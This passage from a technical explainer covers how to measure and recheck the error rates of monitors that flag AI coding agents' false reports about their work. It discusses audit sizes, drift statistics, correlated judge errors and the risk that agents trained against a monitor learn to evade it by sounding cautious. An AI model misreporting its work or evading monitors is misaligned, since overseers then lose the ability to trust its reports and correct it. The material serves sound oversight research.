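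The method can't account for an error unlike the earlier ones. If the company estimates each change in false reports by dividing the change in flags by T₀ − F₀, or 0.593, the errors for updates A to E average zero and have a standard deviation of 60. For the new version, the estimate is 337 fewer false reports and, ignoring sampling error, the adjusted interval runs only from 220 fewer to 455 fewer. The largest past error was 92, but the error for the new version is 537. With so few past cases, Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues recommend resampling them to allow for uncertainty in ρ and γ². This would widen the interval, but resampling the five past errors would not produce one of that size.

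### Selecting and training on the signal

So far the company has only read the monitor. If it uses the monitor to choose between versions, the chosen version's score will usually overstate how good it is. Suppose X is the number of flags a version receives and Y the number of false reports it makes. If both are normally distributed across candidate versions, with means μ, standard deviations σ and correlation r, then

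E(Y | X = x) = μ_Y + r · (σ_Y / σ_X) · (x − μ_X)

Because of regression towards the mean, a version that is two standard deviations better than average on flags is expected to be only 2r standard deviations better on false reports, where r is the correlation between the two.

Suppose the company trains 20 candidates that average 1,000 flags and 500 false reports, with standard deviations of 80 and 60 and a correlation of 0.5. It releases one with 840 flags. Dividing the drop of 160 flags by 0.593 gives an apparent reduction of 270 false reports, to 230. The formula gives an expected 440, a reduction of only 60. Selection has still helped, because the correlation is positive, but by less than a quarter of the apparent amount.

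Selection also distorts the log the company would use to estimate the relation. If the log includes only versions that passed an earlier check on the monitor's score, the range of scores is narrow, and subtracting the usual measurement error can remove more variance than the log contains. In one of Schultzberg's examples, this made a true R² of 0.6 look like 1. Repeated attempts are also a problem, because a team that keeps revising a change until its score just passes the threshold will ship mostly borderline cases, where the risk is highest.

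Optimizing a score hard enough can destroy its relation to the quantity it stands for. Schultzberg simulated a point after which larger gains on the eval began to make users worse off. The shipping rule's failure rate was about 6% before that point, within its 10% limit, and 31% after it. No rule that shipped any changes based on the eval alone could have kept the later rate below 21%. Because shipped changes skip the A/B test, the team would have to A/B test a random share of them to notice the increase.

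Training on the monitor applies this pressure directly, because it rewards whatever lowers the score. In the earlier invented test of the company's probe, wording affected the score six times as much as accuracy did, so an agent trained to reduce the score could lower it far more by sounding cautious than by telling the truth. Experiments have found that models trained against a monitor can learn to avoid detection while continuing to misbehave. If that happened here, the probe would have lower recall and raise fewer flags while the agent made no fewer false reports, and the probe's accuracy before training would not predict its accuracy afterwards. If the company does train on this probe, it should judge the result by labels from a random sample of the new agents' transcripts, including unflagged ones.

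## Rechecking the monitor after deployment

The coding company measured its monitor's error rates on one month of transcripts from one version of its agents. Those figures go out of date when clients bring different tasks or the company replaces the model behind its agents. If the monitor is a judge model on another company's servers, the provider may update it without notice. The labels needed to measure the new error rates often arrive late or, for unflagged transcripts, not at all.

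### Why flagged cases can't reveal missed ones

If engineers check every flag and the number of false reports they find drops from 300 to 200, recall may have dropped from 60% to 40%, or the total number of false reports may have fallen from 500 to 333. Engineers can tell which only by checking unflagged transcripts. If the company then retrains the monitor with unflagged transcripts labeled as harmless, it will train the new version to treat the missed false reports as harmless.

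Schultzberg proves a similar result for the rule that launches product changes based on their eval scores. The share of failures among the untested launches could be anything from 0% to 100%, whatever the A/B tests of changes with middling scores find. In the simulation where the eval stopped predicting benefits to users, a statistical check on the A/B-tested changes detected the problem in only 1.7% of runs. When the team also tested a random 40% of the changes it would otherwise have launched untested, the same kind of check detected it in 96% of runs.

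The number of harmful changes also depended on how the simulated team responded to the audit. Without audits, the team launched 59 harmful changes per run after the relationship broke down. Using the audit results only to re-estimate the rule reduced this to 31, and suspending the rule when the check raised an alarm reduced it to 23.

The coding company can do the equivalent by labeling a random sample of unflagged transcripts and weighting the results, as it did to correct for verification bias. But it needs a much larger sample than Schultzberg's simulated team, because only 0.2% of its unflagged transcripts contain a false report. Nearly a third of the launches that team audited were failures, so it typically detected the problem after auditing about 27.

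### How large an audit has to be

Let p₀ be the old rate of some error, which the company treats as known, and p₁ the higher rate it wants to be able to detect. The number of labels it needs is approximately

n = [ 1.645 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) ]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The two constants give a one-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The company needs about 1,100 honest transcripts to detect a rise in the false-positive rate from 0.7% to 1.4%, though an exact calculation gives closer to 1,200. It needs about 4,000 unflagged transcripts to detect a doubling of missed false reports from 200 to 400. Both samples would contain about eight errors at the old rate and 16 at the new one, so detecting a doubling of any rare rate takes roughly 8/p₀ labels.

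The figure of 1,100 applies mainly before a launch, when the company runs new agents on test tasks. In live traffic, the company can use the number of flags. If the false-positive rate doubled, flags would rise from 1,000 to about 1,700, and labelling 100 of them would be enough to estimate the new rate at between about 1.3% and 1.5%.

There is no such shortcut for missed cases. Detecting a doubling would take 4,000 labels, or about 670 hours of work at ten minutes each. If the company can label only 700 unflagged transcripts a month, it would need nearly six months. With one month's labels, it could reliably detect only a much larger increase, such as a rise from 200 missed false reports to about 950.

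Checking the accumulated labels every month also raises the chance of a false alarm. Twelve independent tests at the 5% level, for example, have a 46% chance of producing at least one. Schultzberg's simulation uses a test that allows repeated checking. A simple version for the false-positive rate starts with the number 1. For each audited honest transcript, the company multiplies the number by 0.014/0.007, or 2, if the monitor flagged it, and by 0.986/0.993 otherwise. As long as the true rate is 0.7%, the expected value stays at 1, and the chance that the number ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The company can therefore check after every label and raise an alarm if the number reaches 20. If the rate had doubled before the audit began, the alarm would take about 1,200 honest transcripts on average.

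The 5% limit holds only if the old rate is 0.7%. The number also tends to shrink while nothing is wrong, so a later change takes longer to detect. Schultzberg's version shortens the delay by averaging over possible starting dates.

### What statistics without labels can show

Drift statistics compare current data with a reference period and need no labels. A common one is the population stability index (PSI). If eᵢ is the share of transcripts in score band i during the reference month and aᵢ the share now, then

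PSI = Σᵢ (aᵢ − eᵢ) · ln(aᵢ/eᵢ)

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) reports that in financial services, a PSI above 0.2 usually counts as a significant shift. That threshold is far too high to catch changes in a rare behaviour. With two bands, flagged and unflagged, the PSI is only 0.007 when the company's flags double from 1% to 2% of transcripts. The company would do better to track the number of flags directly.

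Solozobov tested drift statistics on 590,540 online transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent, by training a simple classifier on the first 30 days and altering the next five 30-day windows. Three measures that don't use labels tracked the classifier's scores, inputs and uncertainty. Their combined score detected a difference in all five windows when noise was added to three of the inputs, and again when both inputs and labels changed. It detected no difference in any window when only the labels changed, with frauds relabelled as legitimate until the recorded fraud rate fell to 0.2%.

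The failure was certain in advance, because a fixed classifier gives the same scores to the same inputs. It illustrates a mathematical limit but is not evidence of how often such changes happen. The successes are also less useful than they look, because Solozobov counted a detection when the combined score was at least 0.05 below its value in an unaltered copy of the same window, which an operator would not have. In the first window with added noise, the input measure had already reached its worst possible value, but the noise had barely affected the classifier's performance. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.179 with the noise and 0.178 without it.

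In their review of production monitoring, Naveed and colleagues also point out that a shift in a model's predictions can be detected without labels but does not show that the predictions have become worse. Only two of their 94 sources monitored concept drift, another name for concept shift.

For the coding company, drift statistics could detect longer sessions, a new programming language or a software fault that gives every transcript the same score, but not 200 extra false reports that score like ordinary honest ones. Estimating performance from the monitor's own probabilities would miss them too. If the monitor gives every flagged transcript a probability of 30%, the estimated precision will be 30% every month, even if the true precision has changed.

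Early labels can be used to estimate the eventual number of reversals. If 40% of the code changes that users eventually reverse are reversed within a week, 48 reversals in the first week suggest a total of 120. But if users have started to react faster and 60% of reversals now come in the first week, the total will be only 80, and the estimate will be too high. Solozobov describes this method and its weakness but does not test the method.

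### Whether agreement can replace labels

Solozobov also proposes comparing several models and treating disagreement as a warning, though this too is untested. Solozobov notes that it can't detect a change that affects all the models in the same way. High agreement also means little when the target is rare. Two monitors with the company's error rates and independent errors would agree on 98.4% of transcripts, even though each missed 40% of the false reports.

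Capture–recapture makes better use of the overlap. Ecologists use it to estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The company would check every flag from both monitors. If they correctly flag n₁ and n₂ false reports, m of which are the same, the estimated total is

N̂ = n₁ · n₂ / m

Suppose each monitor catches 300 of the 500 false reports. If their errors are independent, both catch the same 180, and the formula gives 300 × 300/180, or 500. But some false reports are probably easier for both monitors to detect. If both catch the same 250, the estimate is only 360. Together the monitors have found 350, so the company would think ten false reports were still undetected when 150 were.

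Latent-class models go further and use no labels at all. In 1980, the statisticians Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed how to estimate the error rates of two medical tests without a gold standard, meaning a definitive test of who has the disease. Their method needs two groups with different base rates, such as two sets of clients. In group k, the share of transcripts that both monitors flag is

πₖT₁T₂ + (1 − πₖ)F₁F₂

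where πₖ is the group's base rate, T₁ and T₂ are the monitors' recalls, and F₁ and F₂ are their false-positive rates. Similar equations give the shares that only one monitor flags. Each group supplies three equations, so there are six equations for six unknowns: two base rates, two recalls and two false-positive rates.

The method assumes that each monitor's error rates are the same in both groups. It also assumes conditional independence, meaning that among false reports, and separately among honest ones, one monitor's verdict doesn't help predict the other's. The table shows what happens when the second assumption fails. Each monitor still makes 300 correct flags and 700 false alarms, and the figures ignore sampling error.

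| Flags the monitors share | Capture–recapture estimate | Hui–Walter estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 180 correct, 5 false alarms (independent) | 500 | 500 |
| 250 correct, 5 false alarms | 360 | 358 |
| 180 correct, 350 false alarms | 500 | 1,472 |

Shared false alarms do not affect capture–recapture, because engineers have checked the flags. The Hui–Walter model treats these false alarms as real cases, which nearly triples the estimate. The model has as many unknowns as equations, so it fits the data perfectly in all three rows, and the company can't tell from the fit that the assumption is wrong.

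With three monitors and two groups, there are 14 equations and eight unknowns, and the extra equations make it possible to test for some kinds of dependence. But if all the monitors respond to certain false reports exactly as they do to honest ones, no model of their verdicts can distinguish them.

### Judge models that err together

Judge models' errors can be far from independent. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) asked three small open-weight judges from different developers whether short factual claims were true, without reference material. The claims included 300 made false by changing a number and another 300 made false by changing a name. The average correlation between two judges' misses was 0.40 for numbers and 0.37 for names, whereas independent errors would give zero. At a correlation of 0.40, the company's two monitors would share about 228 correct flags, and capture–recapture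 would estimate about 395 false reports instead of 500.

The three judges unanimously accepted 15.9% of the claims with false numbers and 3.1% of those with false names, respectively 3 and 18 times the rates that independent errors would produce. These rates cover only claims that GPT-4o recognised as false, a filter meant to remove claims that are too hard. Some shared difficulty probably remains, but whatever the cause, a unanimous verdict is weaker evidence than it seems. The multiples can also be unstable. On a third set of 296 claims, the multiple was 55, based on a single accepted claim.

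Larger judges did no better than small ones. Of 190 false scientific claims, the small judges unanimously accepted 10, while a panel of models with 27 to 72 billion parameters accepted 21. Letting the small judges read the abstract of the relevant paper did help. They then unanimously accepted none of the false claims, and the correlation between their misses fell from 0.31 to 0.11. For the coding company, giving a judge the tool log may therefore help more than adding a second judge that reads only the report.

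Zhou and Lin also tested how many labels it takes to notice that a panel has become unreliable. They began with self-contradictory claims, of which the panel's majority vote accepted only 1.3%, then replaced some or all of them with other kinds of false claim. Their rule raises an alarm if the correlation between the judges' misses is above 0.15 and unanimous errors are significantly more common than chance would predict, by a factor of at least 1.5. The table gives the number of alarms in ten audits.

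| New false claims | Share replaced | 25 labelled false claims | 50 | 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed numbers | 10% | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Changed numbers | 100% | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Changed names | 10% | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Changed names | 100% | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Scientific claims | 10% | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Scientific claims | 100% | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The ten audits drew on the same pool of claims, so they are not independent trials, but they suggest that small audits often miss a partial change. Labeling also takes a lot of reading when the target is rare. The company would have to read about 19,000 random transcripts to find 95 false reports.

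Counting misses can reveal a decline sooner. After a complete switch to changed names, the panel accepted 11% of false claims, up from 1.3%. In an audit of 25 labelled false claims, the probability of two or more misses is about 4% at the old rate and about 78% at the new one. Zhou and Lin's rule raised an alarm in three of ten audits. Their rule tests only whether the judges err together, so the company should check recall before it calculates correlations.

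### When a probe and an output monitor fail together

Zhou and Lin tested only judge models. An activation probe and a judge may make less similar errors than two judges would, but some failures are still likely to affect both. An agent that overlooks a failed test isn't lying when it leaves the failure out of its report, so a probe trained to detect lying may miss the error. A judge that reads only the report and the agent's reasoning would probably miss it too, but one that compares the report with the log could catch it.

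Training can also give the two monitors the same weaknesses. A probe trained on a judge's ratings will tend to learn the judge's mistakes. If both monitors rely on confident wording, agents that start to write cautiously could get past both, especially if the company has trained the agents against one of them. Unfamiliar inputs may also be hard for both. In the tests by Kramár and colleagues, attacks rewritten as stories had the highest miss rate for both the Gemini judge and the probe the team selected, although the results do not show whether the two missed the same prompts.

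The two monitors are less likely to make the same errors if they use different evidence and learned from different labels. The company can check for shared errors by running both monitors on every false report that its random audits find. If the audits find 500 false reports and each monitor catches 300 of them (60% recall), both will miss the same 80 (16%) if their errors are independent, but the same 150 (30%) if 250 of the reports they catch are the same. In a cascade, the company would have to run the judge on all the audited transcripts, even those the probe did not pass on.

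### A schedule for rechecking

Some changes call for a recheck immediately, and the kind of change determines where to start.

| Event | First step | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| New judge model, prompt or rating scale | Rescore stored labelled transcripts and reset the threshold | None at first |
| New agent model, system prompt or tools | Refit any probe on the new model's activations, then label flagged and unflagged transcripts | Yes |
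| New clients or longer sessions | Reweight old labels and reset the threshold | Few, if old labels cover the new cases |
| Unexplained change in flags or scores | Look for a software fault, then label about 100 flags | Yes |
| No known change | Continue the random audit every month | Yes |

The company can catch unannounced changes in a judge by rescoring the same few hundred transcripts every week. Since the transcripts don't change, any change in the scores beyond the judge's usual variation must come from the judge or the software around it.

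After any of these events, the company should first confirm that the monitor still receives complete transcripts and returns sensible scores. It can then estimate the false-positive rate from a sample of flags, reset the threshold if necessary, and estimate recall at the new threshold. Probabilities, base-rate estimates and comparisons between versions should come last, because they depend on the earlier results. This work needs people as well as software. Naveed and colleagues found that detection and alerting were largely automated, but setting up monitors and investigating problems still relied heavily on people.

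The company can do these checks only if it has kept the right records. For every transcript, it should store the full text, the tool log, the raw score and the versions of the agent, monitor and judge prompt. With raw scores, it can recalculate error rates at any threshold without running the monitor again. It should also store the threshold and reference period in use at the time, because the same measurement can lead to different conclusions if either one changes, as Naveed and colleagues point out. If the monitor sent a report back for correction, the company should keep both the original and the corrected version. For each label, it should record the date, the reviewer's name and the probability with which it selected the transcript. It will need that probability to calculate the weights.
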